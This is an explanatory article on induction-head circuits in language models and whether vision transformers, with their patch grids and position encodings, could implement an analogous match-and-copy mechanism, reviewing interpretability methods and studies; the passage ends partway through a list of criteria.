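# Induction heads in vision transformers, and whether image attention works by position or by content

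## Attention heads in language and image transformers

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a collection of vectors and passes information between them through an operation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models now use some version of it. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into small squares and fed them to an almost unmodified transformer as if they were words. With enough training images, these vision transformers approached or beat the best convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that slides small filters across a picture.

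Since the two kinds of model share so many components, findings about one might apply to the other. Language models contain a two-step circuit, built around an induction head, that finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it. One question is whether anything in an image transformer does a similar job. A more basic question is whether attention in these models selects its sources by position (the square just to the left, whatever is in it) or by content (the other squares that show fur). Attention by position behaves much like a convolutional filter, while attention by content is closer to a search.

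### Tokens, the residual stream and the attention formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a learned vector. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

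A standard transformer layer consists of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and a set of attention heads, which are the only components that move information between tokens.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn each token into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

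The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score for how well they match. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output at token $i$ is a weighted mixture of values, passed through the fourth matrix:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose there are three tokens and the scaled scores for one query are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the head's output comes from the first token. Attending to a token just means giving it a large weight. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps them in a sensible range. Vaswani and colleagues explain that a dot product of $d$ independent terms with variance 1 has variance $d$,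 and that very large scores would make the softmax's gradient almost zero.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The "Base" vision transformer has 12 layers of 12 heads, with a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 64 numbers per head. The heads' results are usually described as being joined together and multiplied by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the stream independently. This makes it reasonable to study a single head, or to delete one.

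### Where a head attends and what it moves

After substituting the definitions into the formula, the head depends on its weight matrices only through two products. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ (up to scaling), and token $j$ contributes $W_O W_V x_j$ multiplied by its attention weight. The query-key circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it moves given those attention weights.

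Because of this separation, a head cannot favor only particular combinations of words. In the small language models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that uses the earlier word "keep" to make both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. The separation also allows two heads with identical attention patterns to have opposite effects, since one may copy what it reads while the other writes the negative of it. The same researchers saw hints of heads that attend mostly to the current token and erase information in this way.

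Attention heads compute queries and keys from the residual stream, not from the raw input. In any layer after the first, queries and keys can therefore reflect information that an earlier head copied from another position, and the induction circuit depends on this.

### From words to patches

The vision transformer divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ non-overlapping patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. A common setting, 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned linear map turns into a patch token. The model then adds a class token, a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information from the whole image as it passes through the layers. With 197 tokens in total, each head computes a 197 by 197 table of attention weights for every image. Halving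 the patch side to 8 pixels raises the count to 785 tokens and makes the table about sixteen times larger.

After this step, the computation is nearly the same as in a language model, but several important differences affect the search for the same circuits.

A text token comes from a finite list, so "the same token occurred earlier" has an exact meaning. Image patches are continuous, and two patches of the same brick wall will almost never match pixel for pixel. The right description of a patch is also ambiguous. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph notes that a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

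Text also has one direction. GPT-type language models apply a mask that sets the attention weight on all later tokens to zero, so information flows only from left to right. An ordinary vision transformer has no such mask, so every patch can attend to every other. A two-dimensional grid also has no unique previous or next patch. Joseph concludes that the standard definition of induction does not work for images, and leaves open whether some analog exists.

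Next-token prediction directly rewards a language model for finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Most vision transformers are not trained to predict the next element in a sequence, though Image GPT, which generates pictures piece by piece, is an exception. Images are also far more redundant than text. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can often fill in a missing patch from its neighbors with little understanding of objects or scenes. An image model may therefore gain less from searching for a distant match.

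### How patch tokens receive their position

Attention alone does not encode the layout of tokens. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. According to *Active Vision Transformers* (2026), spatial structure therefore has to come from a position encoding or from the content of the tokens. Two position encodings recur in research on image attention.

The original vision transformer learns an absolute position embedding, a vector $e_n$ for each place in the grid, and adds it to the patch token once, before the first layer. These vectors start with no information about the two-dimensional arrangement of the patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column.

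Adding position embeddings to the input puts content and position in one vector from the start. Ignoring normalization, a first-layer score between $x_i + e_i$ and $x_j + e_j$, where $x$ is content and $e$ is position, expands into four terms, which compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Which terms dominate depends on what the head has learned. Absolute embeddings can even let a head prefer a fixed offset. If the embeddings are sine and cosine waves, moving by a set distance rotates them, and Elhage and colleagues note that the query-key matrices can supply that rotation. They found a few mainly positional heads in one-layer language models, including one that attends to the current or the previous token.

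Rotary position embedding works inside every attention layer instead. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, set out the mathematics. Take the components of a query or key in pairs, treat each pair as a complex number, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $n$ and a key at position $m$, the contribution of one pair to the score becomes

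$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q_n\, k_m^{*}\, e^{i(n-m)\theta}\right]$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. The two positions now enter only through their difference, $n-m$. For images, the simplest extension rotates half the pairs according to the column and half according to the row. Heo and colleagues argue that this "axial" version handles diagonal directions badly, and they propose a mixed version in which each pair has a learned frequency for both axes. They also show that the query matrix can absorb a constant phase shift, which allows a rotary head to favor, say, the patch two steps to the right. But $q_n$ and $k_m$ still come from the patches themselves, so rotary embedding doesn't make a head indifferent to content.

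An operation is equivariant to a shift if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and invariant if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged. In symbols, for a shift $T$, equivariance means $f(Tx) = T f(x)$ and invariance means $f(Tx) = f(x)$. For example, locating the coins on a table is equivariant because the locations move with the coins, while counting them is invariant because the total stays the same. A convolutional layer is shift-equivariant by construction, apart from effects at the image border. A vision transformer's attention layers are not guaranteed to be shift-equivariant, so each head has to be tested.

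### How researchers train image transformers

Four training methods account for most of the models in this literature.

Supervised classification trains the network on labeled photographs, such as ImageNet's 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, to predict each photograph's label from the class token's final vector.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs. Training moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch.

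DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), needs no labels or captions. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same picture, and the teacher is a running average of the student's past weights. Its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, add a second objective for individual patches, in which the student reconstructs features instead of pixels. DINOv3 also replaces DINOv2's learned position embeddings with rotary ones (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). According to *What DINO saw* (2026), the switch was apparently meant to keep positional information from leaking into the features.

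Masked autoencoding (MAE), the method of He and colleagues, hides about 75% of an image's patches, or 147 of 196, and trains the network to reconstruct their pixels from the rest. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a small decoder, which the researchers discard after training, predicts the hidden pixels.

MAE is the closest of the four to language modeling because it predicts missing content from context. Classification and CLIP mainly reward a good summary of the whole image. These different objectives could plausibly produce different kinds of heads, but Joseph listed the effect of the training loss as an open question.

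### Testing what a head does

The easiest way to study a head is to draw its attention map by picking a patch and coloring the rest of the image by the weights $A_{ij}$. These maps are a good source of hypotheses, but they don't show what the output-value circuit extracts from a heavily weighted patch, or whether any later layer uses the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence from language models. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that gave identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little.

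In images, position and content are hard to separate because neighboring patches tend to look alike. In a photograph of open sky, a head that always attends one patch to the left could produce nearly the same map as a head that attends to similar-looking patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance across the image at which each head attends and found heads with consistently short distances in the early layers, but either kind of head could produce a short distance. Telling them apart requires changing the content while holding the positions fixed, or the reverse.

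Ablation is the simplest intervention. Researchers replace a head's output with zero or with its average over a dataset, then measure how much the model's performance drops. The average is usually safer, because the rest of the network may never encounter a zero output in normal use. A large drop is good evidence that the model relied on the head, but it doesn't show what the head does.

Activation patching is more specific. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure: choose two inputs that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and save its internal activations, then run it on the second while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved copy. If $m$ measures the behavior of interest, a convenient score is

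$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where "clean" is the input that shows the behavior and "corrupted" the one that doesn't. A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the behavior completely. Joseph gives an example from vision: patching the class token's entry in a single head in layer 11 switched a model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie.

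Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If a behavior needs two heads together, restoring only one won't bring it back, but breaking either one will destroy it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behavior back and breaking one has no effect. This second case is common enough to cause problems. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that take over when researchers disable the main one. In one measured case they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating a single head can badly understate its role. Patching also traces only the difference between the two chosen inputs. Swapping a cat for a dog in the same place can reveal components that respond to the animal, but not ones that respond only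 to its position.

A linear probe tests what information a model's vectors contain, without intervening in the model's computation. Researchers freeze the model, collect its vectors at some layer, and train a linear classifier to predict a property from them, such as the object class or the patch's row in the grid. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) does this with logistic regression throughout vision transformers, including DINOv3. Success shows that a linear map can extract the information from the vectors. Failure is only limited evidence that the model lacks useful information, since a large MAE model in the experiments of He and colleagues reached 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after further training of the whole network. Success also does not show that the model uses the information. Even if a probe recovered every patch's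 grid position from a middle layer, it would still be unknown whether any head in the next layer attends by position.

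## The induction circuit in language models

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in language models with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. These models were small enough for the researchers to trace the heads' behavior back to the weight matrices. The circuit needs both an induction head and, in a different layer, a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it.

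### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose the context is A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, and the model has to predict the next one. B followed A last time, so B is a sensible guess.

In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. At B, it adds a vector to the residual stream that records A as the preceding token. At C it records B, and at the second A it records C. The head attends by position, regardless of what the tokens are.

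In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A. Its keys come mainly from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B describes A. This key matches the query, so the head attends to B. Its output-value circuit then raises B's logit, which is B's score before a final softmax turns the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities. The circuit therefore attends by position in its first step and by content in its second.

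The same thing in symbols: let $p$ mark the previous-token head, and suppose that it attends entirely to the preceding token. Ignoring normalization and other heads, the residual stream at token $j$ after the first layer is $x_j + W_O^p W_V^p x_{j-1}$. The induction head computes its keys from this sum. Leaving out what the first layer added on the query side, its score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is

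$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K W_O^p W_V^p\right) x_{j-1}$$

The first term compares the current token with token $j$. The second, which an induction head relies on, compares it with the token *before* $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because an earlier head's output affects a later head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. In the example, if the second term gives B a scaled score of 4 and the other three tokens score 0, B receives about 95% of the attention.

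B's identity hardly affects where the head attends, but it determines what the head copies. The circuit can therefore repeat any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. If the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads in these models attend to a special start token and contribute almost nothing.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may also do these steps in a different order. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that one of its heads first finds the earlier A and copies that token's position embedding to the second A. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query, which is a form of Q-composition, and attends to the token there. This version only works if the residual stream contains position information, as it does with absolute position embeddings.

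### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a first-layer head, the score between two tokens depends only on those two tokens and their positions. Nothing at B yet indicates that A came before it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A initially share no information, so some earlier operation has to bring A's identity to B before the match can happen.

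One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do a significant amount of copying. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on statistics learned in training. For example, the tokenizer may turn "Ralph" into a single token when a space precedes it, but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the weights already encode which tokens "R" can begin, whereas an induction head only needs the pair to have appeared once in the current context.

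### The repeated-sequence test

This difference can be tested with a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model can predict the repeated tokens only from the earlier copy, because knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such sequences, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

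In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt score the attention part with an explicit formula. They draw 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, append a second copy $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that each repeated token pays to the successor of its first occurrence:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.014.

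The prefix-matching score covers only the query-key circuit, so Olsson and colleagues score copying separately, by converting the head's output into logits and measuring how much of the increase goes to the attended token. The heads with the highest prefix-matching scores were also the most likely to have positive copying scores. Both properties come in degrees, so any list of a model's induction heads depends on a cutoff.

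The weights of the two-layer model are consistent with its behavior. A matrix that mostly maps vectors onto themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, so Elhage and colleagues used positive eigenvalues as a rough sign of both matching and copying. Every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the K-composition term and the output-value circuit. The researchers later found a software bug in one of their composition measurements. The corrected version still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

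In comments published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a more direct check. The Redwood team also trained two-layer models, then replaced each head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from deleting the head this avoided. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head, so that head does almost exactly what its name suggests. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact A B … A matches) recovered about 65%, so the textbook description leaves out about a third of what the head does. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%.

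### Evidence from training and from interventions

Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. They examined 34 language models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A larger difference means the model benefits more from the additional context.

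In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

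Individual predictions also changed where induction should change them. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might be learning to combine layers in general at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. For the large models, they also had only 14 or 15 snapshots per training run, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they weren't.

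To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that the first step of the circuit came for free. In these "smeared key" models, each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models normally fail to develop in-context learning because they lack access to the preceding token. It is much weaker evidence about models with dozens of layers, where many other mechanisms could also contribute.

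The ablations are the strongest evidence. The researchers ran each small model once and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every pattern held at its saved value. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Because the patterns stay fixed, this procedure measures what a head contributes through the content it moves. Zeroing a previous-token head this way would leave the induction head's attention intact, so the result does not measure how much the first step of the circuit matters.

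Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models, which would have been expensive. They grade their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Responsible for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

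The researchers also searched the large models for induction heads that do more than repeat text word for word. Three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-sequence test. One mostly copied text literally. Another attended to the corresponding next word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. The third worked on lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number for its category. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, often skipping lines that shared a word but had the wrong pattern. The researchers describe this as matching something *similar* to A and producing something *similar* to what followed it. They chose these examples by hand, so it is unclear how common such heads are. Any image version of the circuit would need some looser form of matching, because image patches almost never repeat exactly.

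### Different strategies within one model

The basic rule doesn't specify what happens when A has occurred several times. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. They gave it a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. A fourth also spread its attention over the tokens around each match.

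Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, so that it no longer predicted what came next. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. In a harder version, they made three scrambles of the phrase and presented each one three times in random order. Every scramble contained the same tokens, so the heads could not identify the matching one from the current token alone. Most of the heads still attended more to the matching scramble. In the example they show, this pattern emerged after the first three repetitions.

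They suggest an adaptive learning mechanism, perhaps one involving prediction errors. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the head matches on two or more preceding tokens, which could let it tell the scrambles apart. The Redwood team had already found heads that match on two. It's less clear why such a head would need several repetitions before becoming selective. The experiment covers one phrase in one model and measures only attention patterns, so it does not show how much these differences affect the model's predictions.

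### How the two steps form

It is puzzling that training finds the induction circuit, because its two halves seem useless without each other. A previous-token head achieves little unless a later head uses its output, and the later head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works.

Muşat and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which a two-layer model receives $N$ pairs, each consisting of an item and its label. The model then sees one of the items again and has to produce its label. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training moves the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace. In experiments, only three of these 19 parameters grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it, and one outputs that label. Training only these three parameters gave nearly the same learning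 curve, but slightly faster.

The three steps emerge in the reverse of the order the model uses them in. Untrained attention spreads evenly, so at first the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. This average includes the correct label, so the output step can reduce the loss a little by passing it on. The output step therefore emerges first, in a time proportional to $N$.

The matching step forms next. The untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of earlier items at each label, and the causal mask makes an item's trace strongest at its own label. Matching can start from this weak signal, but its gradient shrinks as $1/N^2$. Once matching works, the previous-item step has a strong gradient and forms quickly.

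The total time grows with the square of $N$, so for large $N$, doubling the context length roughly quadruples the learning time. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs are orthogonal, that only the three parameters can change, and that the question always concerns the last pair. It still answers the puzzle in principle. Each half can start learning before the other is finished, because an untrained layer already passes on a little useful information.

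In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the previous-token step alone by training a single attention head to output, at each position, the token just before it. They modeled the head's attention as a mixture of uniform attention and attention only to the previous token, and calculated which mixture is most probable for a given amount of training data. With softmax attention, the most probable solution switches suddenly from uniform to previous-token attention as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, the switch came at about 300 training sequences, with a sharp fall in the loss. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the head first learned to average over the context and then moved gradually toward copying the previous token. Trained networks followed the predictions closely in both cases.

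This result may explain the abruptness that Olsson and colleagues observed, but they followed single models through training, whereas Lavie and colleagues varied the size of the training set. The task used by Lavie and colleagues also rewards the head directly for copying the previous token. In a language model, most of the benefit of that step would come through a later head that uses it. It is still unknown whether the jump still occurs in a two-layer model, and Lavie and colleagues name this question as the natural next step.

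### Induction heads and function-vector heads

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list several words with their opposites and end with a new word. Other researchers have traced this ability to a different kind of head, whose output encodes the task. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a "function vector". Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

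Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and used activation patching to replace the head's output with its average. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

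The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation strongly affected the results of ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on few-example tasks fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. They then repeated the test but spared any head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the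 smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank with scale. The original finding therefore mostly holds for that measure, but it does not show that induction heads are what lets large models learn tasks from examples.

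Induction heads may still be important to how that ability develops. In the Pythia models, a family with public training snapshots, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They propose that induction is a stepping stone toward the more abstract mechanism, but this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. Determining whether induction heads are important to this development would require training a model without them, because ablating heads in a finished model doesn't show their role during training.

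### What the circuit appears to need

For a model to learn induction, its training data has to contain repeats. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset of text, already appear earlier in their context of about 4,000 tokens. Many of these are presumably common words like "the", and what followed "the" last time is a poor guide to what follows it now, so induction must help with a smaller share of tokens. Long contexts don't seem to be necessary. In another of the comments published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reports that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. Lieberum attributes this more to how useful induction is for a particular dataset than to anything about the model.

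Training also has to reward the model for predicting the repeats. Next-token prediction does this at every position, but a loss on the final answer alone can be enough: Muşat and colleagues obtained the circuit that way. When Godey and Artzi gave language models a separate output component that can point to an earlier position and copy its token, the models relied on fewer induction heads. This fits the idea that induction heads form partly because nothing else in a standard model does the copying.

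The last requirement is two attention layers, or a substitute for the first. The smeared-key models needed only one layer because their keys already contained information about the preceding token. A standard transformer needs a head in an earlier layer to move that information, and in text a token has only one immediately preceding token.

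## What an image version of the induction circuit would have to do

A patch in a grid has no single predecessor, but it has neighbors to its left and above it, and these could play the same role.

### A two-dimensional example

This example is a grid of 30 patches in which a 2 by 2 motif appears twice. The dots stand for unrelated patches, and the question mark is the second D, which a mask hides from the model.

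```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  A  B  .  .  .
.  C  D  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  A  B
.  .  .  .  C  ?
```

Two fixed-offset heads in an early layer could perform the first step. One attends from every patch to the patch on its left, the other attends to the patch above, and each adds what it reads to the residual stream. The residual stream at both the first D and the question mark then encodes that C is on the left and B is above. In a later layer, a matching head attends from the question mark to the first D because they share this information, and copies D's content.

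The query is harder to build for a masked image patch than for a text token. In the sequence A B C A, the second A is visible and supplies the query, so only the keys need information from an earlier head. Every masked patch starts as the same learned vector, so its query also has to be built with information from its neighbors.

To see this in symbols, write $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the patch vectors, $m$ for the mask vector, and $L$ and $U$ for the output-value matrices of the left-hand and upper heads. Ignoring position embeddings and normalization, the matching head's score between the question mark and the first D is

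$$(m + Lc + Ub)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(d + Lc + Ub)$$

The useful terms compare $Lc$ with $Lc$ and $Ub$ with $Ub$. Terms that begin with $m$ don't help, because $m$ contains nothing about this particular gap. The image circuit therefore needs Q-composition and K-composition together.

If each agreeing neighbor adds 3 to the scaled score and every other patch scores 0, the first D gets about 41% of the attention with the left-hand record alone and about 93% with both records. These figures assume that the head ignores the question mark, whose record matches itself perfectly. Without some penalty on mask vectors as keys, the head would split its attention almost evenly between the first D and the question mark, which is an empty patch.

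Small text models learn a one-dimensional version of this arrangement. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The models had up to three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In models with at least two layers, one first-layer head recorded the token on the left, another recorded the token on the right, and heads in the next layer attended from the mask to the matching place. The researchers split the matching heads' scores into terms like the ones above. The term in which the same neighbor head supplied both query and key contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4.

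In these models, the repeat multiplied the probability of the correct token by a geometric mean of about 10 when one token on each side of the mask matched the source. The factor rose to about 73 with two matching tokens on each side, and longer matches added almost nothing.

*CUPID* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection, explains that mask vectors in MAE enter only in the decoder. A head that forms its query at a masked patch would therefore have to be in the decoder, which researchers discard after training. The encoder could still prepare the records at visible patches.

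Random masking also removes much of the evidence. In the example, the model needs the first D and both copies of B and C. If the second D is hidden and MAE hides 75% of patches at random, all five are visible less than once in 1,000 times. Larger repeats give the model many more chances, because it could use any visible neighbors that the two places share. Induction seems to depend on whether the nearby context stays visible. Catruna and Radoi found that it stayed strong with 90% of tokens masked, as long as the two tokens on each side of the gap were visible, but nearly disappeared when they hid those tokens.

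Another way to build the query is to start from a rough guess at the missing content. *RETHINED* (2025) presents a network for inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a picture. The network first makes a coarse guess at the missing region, then uses the guess to find similar known patches and blends their content into the gap. This procedure is built into the network's design, but an ordinary transformer could conceivably learn something similar, with early layers producing a blurry guess and a later head using it to find similar patches.

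### Matching patches that are never identical

A hand-written match-and-copy algorithm works on real images. *Texture Synthesis by Non-parametric Sampling* (Efros and Leung, 1999) adapts Claude Shannon's method of generating English-like text, which picks each letter according to what followed the preceding few letters in a book. The program grows a texture one pixel at a time. To fill a pixel, it compares the known pixels around it with every window of the same size in a sample image, keeps the closest matches, and copies the center pixel of one of them. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the program scores each window by a sum of squared differences, giving more weight to nearby pixels and skipping unknown ones.

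The size of the window determined what the program could reproduce. On a picture of rings, a window 5 pixels wide gave only curved fragments. A wider one gave whole rings scattered at random, and the widest, at 23 pixels, also reproduced the spacing between them. The program could also fill holes in a photograph using the rest of the image. Images therefore contain repeats that a copying mechanism can use, at least in textures, but these results don't show whether gradient descent finds such a mechanism.

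Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, studied how transformers learn to match continuous vectors, no two of which are equal. Each input is a series of independent random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ followed by a query $e$. The query is related to just one of them, at a hidden position $t_0$, and the model has to output $v$, a transformed copy of the next vector:

$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

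Here $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The design removes several shortcuts. The model can't memorize pairs, because each vector is independent of the one after it. The matching vector has the same distribution as the others, so the model can identify it only by comparing it with the query. Its position is random, so the model can't find it by attending at a fixed offset.

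In a two-layer transformer, the loss stayed flat, then dropped sharply and leveled off near the noise floor. As it dropped, scores for previous-token and induction heads rose from around chance to nearly 1. Gonon and colleagues also varied depth up to 32 layers and context length up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings failed to train, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head. Four types of sequence model without attention did much worse, even with 30 times as many training steps.

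The learned circuit also transferred to new data. The researchers froze a trained model's attention layers and retrained only its input and output maps to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, given a few examples. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that training from scratch required. This task differs greatly from matching patches within one picture, because each drawing enters the model as a single token.

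Part of the paper's theory is useful for thinking about images. In a simplified model with the previous-token step built in, the margin between the true match and a distractor at position $t$ is

$$(e_{t_0} - e_t)^\top W e$$

where $W$ is the combined query-key matrix. In successful runs this margin kept growing, so attention settled on a single vector. The researchers proved this for training runs that drive the loss to zero and meet some further technical conditions. Their distractors are independent of the query, though, which makes large margins easier to achieve. In a photograph, hundreds of patches of the same lawn may resemble the query about equally well. Exact repetition is clearly unnecessary for the circuit to form, but it's much less clear that natural images supply a distinct enough match.

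### What would count as evidence

An image transformer would have a circuit of this kind if it met four conditions:

- A head writes the content of a patch's neighbors into that patch's residual stream, in a form that keeps their directions apart.
- A later head attends from a masked patch to the patch with matching neighbors, even when the distance and direction between the two vary from image to image.
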